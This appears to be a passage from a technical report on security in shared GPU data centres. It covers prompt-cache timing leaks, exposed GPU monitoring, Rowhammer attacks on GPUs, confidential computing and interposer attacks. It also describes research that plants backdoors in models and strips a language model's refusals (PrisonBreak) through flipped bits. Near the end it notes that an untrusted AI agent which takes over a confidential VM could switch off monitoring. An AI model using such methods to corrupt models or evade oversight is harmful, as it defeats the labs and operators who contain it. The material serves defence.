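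Wang and Oswald consider GPUs easier targets than CPUs in some respects. GPUs run thousands of threads at once, which gives an attacker many chances to create and measure contention. Their performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is, are also more openly available. But NVIDIA publishes few details of its chips, and researchers often have to work out the design of a cache before they can attack it. A result from one generation may therefore not hold on the next, and a lack of known attacks on a new GPU is weak evidence that it is safe.

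An experiment also needs to match how the data centre assigns its GPUs. If two programs take turns on a card in a laboratory, the result is relevant to a cloud that shares GPUs in that way. It has little bearing on a tenant who rents a whole node, because no neighbour can run code on the same chip. Wider boundaries remove more of the shared parts:

| Source of the leak | MIG partition | Virtual machine with whole GPUs | Whole node | Whole rack |
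|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU compute units and main cache | Mostly closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| CPU caches | Open | Open unless tenants have separate CPUs | Closed | Closed |
| Load on NVLink | Depends on the set-up | Reduced by partitions | Reduced by partitions | Closed |
| Load on cluster networks | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Prompt cache of a shared model | Open | Open | Open | Open |

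MIG is rated "mostly" because its partitions remain on one chip and may share smaller structures that the operator cannot see or divide. NVLink partitions control which GPUs may exchange data, but they do not necessarily hide how busy a shared switch is. NVIDIA expects hypervisors to guard against contention attacks and leaks through CPU caches, and advises operators to monitor for both. Contention on a chip can alter data as well as reveal it, as in Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in neighbouring rows of memory.

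Prompt caches are marked open in every column because the customers share one running model. Serving software can keep the attention cache from the opening of one prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same words. The customer can see the time this saves. If the model reads 10,000 tokens per second, a new 5,000-token opening takes half a second to process, while a stored one takes almost no time. An attacker could send a guess and infer from a fast reply that someone had recently sent the same text.

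The attacker has to guess the text exactly from its first word, which is impractical for a long private message. Guessing is easier if the text is a standard form with one unknown field, such as a name from a list of 1,000. Short guesses are also harder to measure, because a 50-token opening saves only 5 milliseconds at the same speed, which ordinary network delays can hide. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, since the first attempt puts the guess into the cache and makes every later attempt fast.

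In data centres, one copy of a model often answers many customers. The serving software can protect them from one another by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but the provider then has to process a prompt opening shared by several customers once for each of them. A company that runs its own copy of a model on its own nodes is safe from outsiders, but its internal teams could still test guesses about one another's prompts.

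### Monitoring data that crosses boundaries

An attacker may not need to measure anything if the operator's monitoring software publishes the measurements. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (October 2026) reports that scans by the security company Lava between March and May found more than 2,000 servers that showed their GPU monitoring data to anyone on the internet, without a password or encryption. The servers had over 12,000 GPUs, including H100s, H200s and B300s, and belonged to nearly 300 organisations.

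The data came from DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that reports each GPU's model, temperature, power, memory use and activity. Steady activity for weeks suggests a training run, and a daily rise and fall suggests a service with human users. Memory use is a less reliable guide to a model's size, because serving software often reserves most of the memory in advance. A second tool, Node Exporter, showed the InfiniBand or similar network cards of 12,096 servers and the cards' firmware versions, which an attacker can check for known flaws.

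Lava measured exposure to the internet, not exposure between tenants. DCGM Exporter reads metrics from every GPU on a host, so a tenant who can connect to it can monitor the GPUs of another tenant on that host, however well MIG or a hypervisor separates them. A firewall at the edge of the data centre would block Lava's scan but not a tenant's connection to the exporter from inside.

Cloud providers cannot always prevent this exposure for their customers. Lava found 71 exposed copies of DCGM Exporter at the GPU cloud company Voltage Park, which confirmed that customers had installed all of them. Lava researcher Michael Katchinskiy advises restricting such tools to a private network connection and limiting who can reach it. On a shared host, the operator should also filter the data so that each tenant sees only its own GPUs.

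The exporter had a flaw too, CVE-2026-47483. About a quarter of the exposed servers also offered diagnostic functions that an outsider could overload until the exporter crashed. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 4.8.2. A crash would hide GPU activity from the operator just when that activity might reveal a contention attack, and the overload could slow other work on the host.

The exporter also publishes each GPU's permanent identification number. A former tenant who had noted these numbers could find the machine again from outside and see from its activity when the next tenant had started work. They would not need to rent servers repeatedly to find it, as Eclypsium did for Cloudborne.

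## Bit flips that cross between workloads on a GPU

Access controls on a GPU stop one program from writing to another's memory. But memory cells are so close together that heavy use of one row can change bits in the next, even if the two rows belong to different users. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer and have studied it in main memory for more than a decade. Since 2025 they have also used it on GPUs, first to ruin a model's accuracy and then to take control of the server.

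### How one row disturbs another

A DRAM chip has to open, or "activate", a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. This is normally harmless because the memory refreshes every row at short intervals. A bit flips only if a program activates a neighbouring row enough times between two refreshes.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured how often this refresh happens on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards. Each row got a refresh every 22 milliseconds. A memory chip consists of sections called banks, and a bank has to wait about 45 nanoseconds between activations. The most that an attacker can fit in is therefore

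22 ms ÷ 45 ns ≈ 490,000 activations.

In earlier tests on main memory, the first bit flips came after far fewer activations. It took about 139,000 in DDR3, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

Memory makers responded to bit-flip attacks with target-row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours an extra time. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers use decoy rows to hide the ones that cause the bit flips. This technique also worked on GDDR6.

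### One flipped bit in a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. The value of an ordinary number in this format is

(−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent − 15</sup> × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024).

The table shows a weight of about 0.05 before and after two different flips.

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
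|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0 | 01010 (10) | 1001100110 (614) | 0.04999 |
| Last fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01010 (10) | 1001100111 (615) | 0.05002 |
| First exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11010 (26) | 1001100110 (614) | 3,276 |

The first flip makes almost no difference. The second adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A layer of a neural network adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so one weight of 3,276 among others near 0.05 can dominate the sum. The error then passes to every later layer. Nearly all the weights in a typical model are vulnerable to this, because any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the first exponent bit.

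In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues found eight bit flips across four memory banks of the A6000. They used such flips against five image-recognition models, and a single flip in the first exponent bit of a weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent. In one case, accuracy fell from 80 to 0.1 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. The attacker needed error correction (ECC) to be off and needed data in the same memory bank as the victim's, which can happen when two tenants take turns on a GPU.

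### From page tables to the host

Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones with page tables. These tables are stored in GPU memory, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them. Each entry gives the location of a block of memory and whether that block is in GPU memory or main memory. If a flip redirects one of the attacker's own entries to another page table, the attacker can rewrite the translations and access all of GPU memory.

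Three attacks of this kind became public in April 2026, all on cards with ECC off. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards from the Ampere and Ada generations and found nearly all of their A6000s vulnerable. They averaged 129 flips per bank, compared with two in GPUHammer. The flips let an ordinary program read and write all of the host's main memory. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also forged page tables to reach the host. Tom's Hardware reports that they found 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a gaming card.

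GDDRHammer and GeForge both require the IOMMU to be off, because when it is on, it confines the GPU to its assigned part of main memory. Many machines leave it off, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes this as the default in the start-up settings.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works with the IOMMU on. The GPU stays within its permitted area of main memory, where the NVIDIA driver keeps some of its own data. The driver relies on this data being correct, so corrupting it makes the driver write to other parts of the host's memory on the attacker's behalf. This gives the attacker root access (full administrator rights) on the host. The IOMMU works as designed, but it does not check the values the GPU writes to permitted addresses.

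GPUBreach also demonstrated attacks that stayed within the GPU. It copied secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and read a language model's weights from GPU memory. In another test, it changed one instruction in NVIDIA's code for matrix calculations, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were still correct, so comparing them with a clean copy would not have revealed the cause.

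### Error correction and GPUThor

A simplified code shows which errors ECC can repair. Suppose the memory stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The hardware reads all four copies and takes the majority value.

| Flips in 0000 | Memory contains | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Corrects it to 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because it could have been either value |
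| Three | 0111 | "Corrects" it to 1111, the wrong value |

Real ECC is far more compact, but the kind on these GPUs has the same limits. It corrects one flip in a small group of bits and detects two, but three can look like one. NVIDIA does not publish the details, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from their tests in *GPUThor* that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. The earlier attacks caused so few flips that two rarely fell in the same group, so ECC was enough to stop them.

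GPUThor made flips far more common. The researchers discovered that target-row refresh on these cards acts only about once in every 72 refresh commands, while earlier work had assumed that it acted at each one. They also found a way to spend more of the available activations on the rows that matter and fewer on decoys. With ECC off, they measured these rates on four Ampere workstation cards:

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes, in four banks |
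|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 |

The A5000 also had two triple flips within 16 bytes. The higher rates make attacks much faster. With ECC off on the A6000, taking over the host needed 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes using GPUThor's.

The GPUThor paper demonstrates root access with error correction (ECC) enabled on only one of its four cards, the A6000. The other three were in rented cloud machines whose provider did not let customers enable ECC, so the researchers could only show that those cards produce the double flips that ECC can't repair. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* that the attack gave root access on all four cards with ECC enabled.

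On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected without warning. A detected but uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At the observed rate of about one an hour and 0.3 hours per recovery, an attacker could keep a server out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

Both kinds of error also let the researchers take over the host. After a detected error, programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them, which was long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. The silent error didn't stop the programs, so the researchers could use GPUBreach's method, which works with the IOMMU on. They needed about four days to find suitable cells, and then under two minutes to gain control of memory. The result with both defences on depends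 on a single triple flip, found on one card, although the A5000's higher rates suggest that such flips are not unique to that card.

| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Makes no difference | Ruined accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | Off | Off | Access to all of the host's memory |
| GeForge | Off | Off | Access to all of the host's memory |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | Root access to the host |
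| GPUThor, double flip | On | Off | Root access to the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | On | On | Root access to the host |

### NVIDIA's advice

In July 2025 NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell. While working on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that still rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. On GDDR6 cards, ECC uses about 6 per cent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent.

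NVIDIA issued new advice in August 2026, after the GPUThor attack. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers among research institutions, NVIDIA recommends that operators use ECC and the IOMMU together and not treat ECC as a complete defence. It also advises them to review how they share GPUs, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. In September, TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that there was still no patch. A driver update cannot fully solve a problem in the memory chips, and the GPUThor researchers want future GPUs to have stronger error correction or memory that counts the activations of each row. They planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026.

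Until then, monitoring is one of the few defences an operator can add to existing cards. A sudden rise in corrected errors may mean an attacker is searching for weak cells. But the GPUThor tests showed that the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple flip counts as an ordinary correction. The operator should therefore investigate a rise early, before the attacker finds a combination of flips that ECC cannot handle.

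### Damaging a model and planting a backdoor

Ruining a model is much easier than planting a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger. But a backdoor is harder to notice because the model can still pass ordinary tests, whereas a ruined model gives bad answers.

Li, Meng and colleagues reported in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) that one flipped bit can be enough for a backdoor. The attacker must already have a copy of the model, which they use to choose a weight whose change barely affects normal answers and then to calculate a trigger that exploits the change. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues removed a language model's refusals with at most 25 flips. This jailbreak needs no trigger, but the attacker still has to study the model to choose the bits.

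An attacker who knows which bit to flip can do so only if it is stored in one of the memory's weak cells, the ones that can be made to flip. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per GB, about 224 of its bits would be on weak cells. One bit in 16 is the first exponent bit of a weight, so around 14 of these flips could cause serious damage. But the chance that one particular bit is on a weak cell is about one in 500 million. GPUThor's rate on the A6000 raises this to about one in 70,000. Attackers can improve the odds further if they can influence where the victim's data is placed in memory.

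Attacks on page tables avoid this difficulty. Once attackers control the address translations, they can read the victim's weights and then write new values wherever they like, with no further flips. This would give them the copy of the model and the precise control that a backdoor needs. GPUBreach demonstrated reading weights and changing code, but did not plant a backdoor.

### Workstation cards and data-centre GPUs

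All of these flips occurred on GDDR6 cards, while the GPUs that train the largest models use HBM. Results from other types of memory are reassuring, but few tests have been done.

| Memory | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060; RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Flips |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40 and Ada workstation cards | No flips with GPUThor's method |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips with GPUThor's method |
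| HBM2 | A30 | No flips with GPUThor's method |
| HBM3 and HBM3e | H100, H200, B300 | No attack demonstrated |

The Next Web adds that NVIDIA reported no flips on cards with HBM2e, a type used in the A100.

Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of the A30's 24 GB, using a method they had developed for GDDR6. They suggest that the cards without flips either have a different form of target-row refresh, which a more sophisticated attack might bypass, or are not vulnerable. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, so HBM cells are not immune in principle. The same team went from eight flips on one card to hundreds of thousands per GB on another in about a year, so cards that show no flips with today's methods may show them with later ones.

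From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder to crash another workload. This does not help against a triple flip that ECC miscorrects, because the GPU detects no serious error. The GPUThor paper argues that such flips would allow a takeover on these GPUs as well, but nobody has shown that an attacker can cause them there.

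### When a GPU has one tenant at a time

Giving each GPU only one tenant removes the threat that GPUHammer demonstrated, because the GPU's memory then holds no other tenant's model to damage or copy. Hardware partitions of a GPU offer less certainty, because Lin and colleagues did not test them in GPUBreach.

A program that has a GPU to itself can still attack the host by flipping bits in its own page tables. A bare-metal tenant gains little from this because it already has root access, but a program in a container can break out and reach everything else on the host, including the channels to the BMC. A laboratory that evaluates an untrusted AI agent in a container faces the risk of a breakout even if no other workload shares the GPU.

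Running a workload in a virtual machine with its own GPU should limit the damage. Because the driver runs inside that virtual machine, GPUBreach's method would probably give the attacker control of only that virtual machine, as long as the IOMMU is on. GPUBreach did not test this arrangement. Virtual machines on the same server also share main memory, and researchers have flipped bits in both DDR4 and DDR5, so a sensitive workload is safer on a node of its own.

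A proper handover clears the GPU's memory, including any flipped bits, but not the card's repair record. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank on these cards has eight spares. The researchers' A6000 used up the spares in one bank within 18 hours and then flagged itself as due for replacement. Later errors in that bank stayed at the same locations even after a reset. An operator should therefore compare the number of replaced rows before and after each lease. A jump during one lease could mean the card is failing or was attacked, and either is a reason to keep it out of the pool.

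## Encrypted execution on GPUs

Virtual machines and partitions protect tenants from one another, but not from the operator. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, including an attacker who breaks into it, can read any tenant's memory. Confidential computing aims to remove that access. The CPU encrypts a tenant's memory with a key that the host's software never receives, and the GPU blocks the host from reading model data. A laboratory could then rent servers without exposing its weights to the servers' owner, or let an outside evaluator query a model without being able to copy it.

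Mathematical methods such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, serve the same purpose. Wang and Oswald consider protected hardware faster and easier to deploy. But users of protected hardware have to trust its manufacturer, and it is difficult to prove that the design is secure.

### One job from start to finish

An NVIDIA GPU cannot provide this protection by itself. It needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the sequence from NVIDIA's side. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details independently. A typical job runs as follows:

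1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU closes off most of its memory as a "protected region". ACM Queue describes two firewalls around this region, one against the CPU and one against other GPUs on NVLink.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that it uses for no other machine.
3. The GPU driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's firmware. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
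4. A verifier checks signed reports from the CPU and the GPU against reference values.
5. If both pass, the model's owner sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts them again with one of the session keys. It puts the result in a "bounce buffer", a piece of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it into the protected region.
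7. The GPU computes on the decrypted weights, and the answers return by the same route.
8. At the end, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before anyone outside can see that memory again. The CPU destroys the virtual machine's key.

An operator can ignore a failed firmware check but cannot decrypt the weights without the key, so step 5 gives the owner a veto. The owner's key server has to decide whether to release the key, because the GPU does not enforce the check by itself. According to NVIDIA (2025), the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready, but a user can mark it by hand without checking anything. The key server should also encrypt the key so that only the virtual machine named in the CPU's report can read it, since the key passes through the untrusted host.

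The encrypted link also protects against tampering. Each message carries a tag calculated with the session key, so the receiver can detect and reject altered messages. Both ends count the messages and include the count in the encryption, so the receiver also rejects a recorded message if an attacker resends it. Each key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data before it needs replacing. In August 2025 NVIDIA did not yet support replacing keys during a session in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, so tenants had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones.

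### Encrypted or only locked

The protection differs between GPU generations. The H100 and H200 are Hopper GPUs, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs. Rubin is the newest generation.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD CPU | Protected by NVIDIA's Vera CPU |
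| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted in eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted, for 72 GPUs |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Locked, not encrypted | Locked; sources disagree about encryption | Protected; method unclear |
| Network to other nodes | Outside the protection | Outside the protection | Outside the protection |

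Data in "locked" memory is readable, and the GPU protects it by controlling who may request it. Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs also encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says that the B100 does. Jain and colleagues write that neither Hopper nor Blackwell does, because decrypting the weights at every use would slow the GPU too much. NVIDIA's own papers support Jain's group. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted NVLink as Blackwell's addition and do not list encrypted HBM. NVIDIA does mention encrypted memory for one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package. An owner of weights should assume that anyone who gets past the GPU's access controls can read HBM.

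NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Instead, it gives all eight GPUs and their switches to one virtual machine, so no other tenant shares those links, but someone with physical access could still tap them. Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*.

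A rack of Blackwell GPUs may still lack full support for confidential computing because of its CPUs. The GB200 NVL72 uses NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as supported only on Vera. The protected Blackwell systems are therefore servers with Intel or AMD processors. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that Rubin will protect 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as a single domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every bus in this domain is encrypted. A trillion-parameter model would fit easily inside it. These protections are NVIDIA's claims, however, and independent researchers have so far concentrated on the H100.

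Software support has also come later than the hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited the B200 to one GPU per confidential virtual machine, which is not enough for the largest models. Blackwell can in principle encrypt the link to the CPU in hardware, without bounce buffers. But Gu and colleagues note that driver version 590 still used the buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained initial support for the faster method only in February 2026.

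### What the protection costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that protected inference runs at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. The test used a B300 server and a model with 397 billion parameters, at 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous users. Throughput fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent, with an average of 3.9 per cent, and only two of the 14 combinations reached 98 per cent of normal speed. The results cover steady operation and exclude model loading time and the wait for the first word of an answer.

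The independent figures for inference are similar. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and as requests grew longer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a loss of less than 7 per cent for most queries and almost none for large models. Jain and colleagues, who propose a different defence, cite a higher figure of 10 to 20 per cent for the added delay. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and starting each piece of work, since the calculations run at normal speed. Large models spend more time calculating for each transfer, so they slow down less.

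A company serving a model on 1,000 nodes, at the earlier assumed price of $40 an hour each, would have to buy about $1.2 million of extra computing a month to make up for a 3.9 per cent loss. That is noticeable but small compared with its monthly bill of $28.8 million.

Training on several GPUs is a much harder case. After each training step, the GPUs exchange corrections to the weights, and the sender may have to encrypt each message and the receiver decrypt it. In 2025, Lee, Wang and colleagues found that each step of this kind of training on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average as without protection, and nearly 42 times as long in the worst case. Their figures do not apply to Blackwell's built-in NVLink encryption, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode avoids this slowdown by leaving NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA's B300 test did not include training.

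When training runs across many nodes, network cards normally read GPU memory directly, through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing in its August 2025 release, so data has to pass through the CPU's memory to reach the network. Because a cluster training a frontier model exchanges data constantly, this would probably slow it far more than it would slow a server answering queries.

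### What an independent analysis found

NVIDIA publishes little about how its protection works internally, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the traffic between a confidential virtual machine and one H100.

Researchers first tested the firewall by reading every address in the 16 MB area through which a host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of the addresses returned zero. But 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do.

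The bulk of the data on the link was encrypted. The weaknesses were in the messages that coordinate the work:

| Traffic | What a hostile host could do |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | See when commands run; possibly repeat, reorder or drop them |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Estimate the size of a transfer from its timing |
| Instructions to wipe freed memory | See them and tamper with the signal that the wipe has finished |
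| Programs and user data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these findings exposed a model's weights. The driver waits for the wipe signal before treating the memory as clean, but the signal is unprotected. A host could not forge the signed order to wipe, but it might report completion too early. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the coordination data too.

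The last row shows the largest gap, because the weights travel by that route. The researchers could see which keys the software requested and infer how it probably used them, but could not confirm that it encrypted everything. They also had access to only one GPU at a time, so they did not test NVLink.

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can get the weights before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's designs, including one from 2026 on leaking data from TDX through the performance counters of a neighbouring CPU core. Makers can fix many such flaws with updates, so a model's owner has reason to withhold the key from CPUs with old firmware.

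### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on encrypted main memory that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. All three require someone to open the server and install the board.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed data that Intel's SGX protects; defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
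| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys that allow forged reports for SGX and TDX; also took a signing key from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three to AI servers because it works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use, and on TDX, which NVIDIA used in its B300 test.

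Battering RAM behaves like an ordinary connector while the server starts and checks its memory. It then redirects some addresses, so that the processor reads or writes data in the wrong place. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. Both rely on these processors producing the same encrypted value whenever they write the same data to the same address. By recognising repeated values, an observer can learn enough about a cryptographic calculation to recover its key without breaking the memory encryption.

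Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one server's memory. Whoever holds the key can sign a report claiming that a job runs in a protected virtual machine when it runs in an ordinary one. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs, although the attack did not break the GPU itself. A genuine GPU report does not prove that the GPU belongs to the virtual machine in the CPU's report, so an attacker can present a genuine GPU report with a forged CPU report. A model's owner who believed both would send the attacker the key for the weights.

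Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" but listed protection against devices on the PCIe and DDR buses as a goal. NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to protect main memory, so its goal for the DDR bus went beyond what they promise.

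Excluding physical attacks is awkward for a technology meant to protect tenants from the operator, whose staff can open the servers. It is more reasonable if the tenant mainly fears a remote intruder or another tenant. A tenant can also accept attestation reports only from machines whose identities the operator registered in a guarded building. This stops an attacker from using a key stolen from an unregistered server, but not one stolen from a registered server.

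HBM is probably harder to tap than main memory, even though its contents are readable. It is in the same package as the GPU and has no socket where someone could insert a board. Gu and colleagues expect that trying to probe it would carry a high risk of destroying the chip.

### Hiding where the weights are

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for the readable data in HBM and for servers without any protected mode. It rearranges a model in three ways:

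1. While the model loads and runs, CloakLM fills the spare capacity of the link between CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic. This slows anyone copying data over the same link.
2. It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer reveal their sequence.
3. It scatters each layer over pages of 2 MB in random places, and can reshuffle them later. The GPU's page tables keep track of the pages, so programs run without changes.

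CloakLM reduced the share of a model's address ranges that were in unbroken stretches of physical memory from more than 90 per cent to less than 3 per cent. The researchers then copied the GPU's memory and tried different orders of the pieces, looking for one in which the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. Those 64 MB take up only 32 pages, but the pages can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> different orders.

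A cleverer attacker could avoid trying every page order. If the secret model is a modified version of a public one, for example, the attacker could match each page to the most similar part of the public model. The published test did not include such an attack. CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy host, whereas confidential computing assumes the host cannot be trusted.

CloakLM caused no measurable delay in answering queries. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added between 9 and 36 seconds to loading models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 18 minutes longer to load. The traffic slowed theft by making a 48 GB copy over the link take more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. A thief could still copy one GPU's 250 GB share of a trillion-parameter model in about 42 minutes, so the traffic helps only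 if someone notices the theft in that time.

The tests used L40S cards, which have GDDR6 memory, and models of at most 30 billion parameters, so the overhead on HBM and on larger models is an estimate. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing, and the two cover different gaps. But there is much less evidence for CloakLM, and choosing it over encryption would be unwise where a server supports both.

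### What AI laboratories have asked for

OpenAI asked for this kind of protection in May 2024, in a list of six proposals for securing AI infrastructure. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that an owner could encrypt a model for particular GPUs. Current GPUs have this identity and can prove it, but in the sequence above the virtual machine first decrypts the weights in main memory, which the interposer attacks target.

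In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference. A customer's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches software that has passed attestation, and the same method can protect the weights. The design can also use AI chips that lack their own protected mode if a protected environment on the CPU controls them. These chips then depend on the security of the link to the CPU and of the machine around them. The publication described the design and its risks, not a finished service.

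Meta has described a system in use, Private Processing, which it announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp. The system runs on confidential virtual machines and GPUs in confidential mode, and is meant to keep users' messages from Meta itself. A system for protecting a frontier model's weights would have to cover many more GPUs and handle training as well as inference.

### What is left to clean

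Confidential computing makes part of the handover between tenants easier, because the most sensitive data either becomes unreadable when its key is destroyed or never reaches the host unencrypted.

| Carrier | After a protected session | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted remains without a key | Confirm that the virtual machine has ended |
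| GPU memory | Wiped by the GPU | Confirm the reset, and test the wipe with markers |
| Drives and shared storage | Everything the tenant saved, readable unless the tenant encrypted it | Erase the drives or destroy the keys |
| Firmware of the BMC, DPU, drives and network cards | Unchanged | Check it and restore it if necessary |
| GPU's mode setting | Unchanged | Set the mode that the next tenant needs |

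As in Bolted, the tenant checks the firmware at the start of the lease and relies on it to wipe the memory at the end. But NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so the tenant cannot read the code that does the wiping. The wipe also happens after the tenant has left, and the tenant gets no proof of it.

Malicious firmware can do less harm to a protected tenant. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that attached devices cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory by default, and that the GPU shows the BMC only basic information about its health. Eclypsium's attack, which changed a model's answers through a DPU, should therefore fail against weights in a confidential virtual machine, though Eclypsium has not reported testing this. A compromised BMC could still cut the power, and its firmware would remain for the next tenant, who may not use the protection. Bare-metal tenants cannot use this form of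 protection because it requires a hypervisor.

The protection also hides a workload from people who may have good reasons to watch it. An operator cannot inspect the memory of a confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode. A laboratory evaluating an untrusted AI agent therefore loses one way of noticing an attack. The laboratory can put its monitoring inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gains control of that machine could switch the monitoring off. A safer arrangement is to run the model in the confidential virtual machine and the agent's tools in a separate, ordinary one that the laboratory can inspect.

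## Hardware that is compromised before or below any reset

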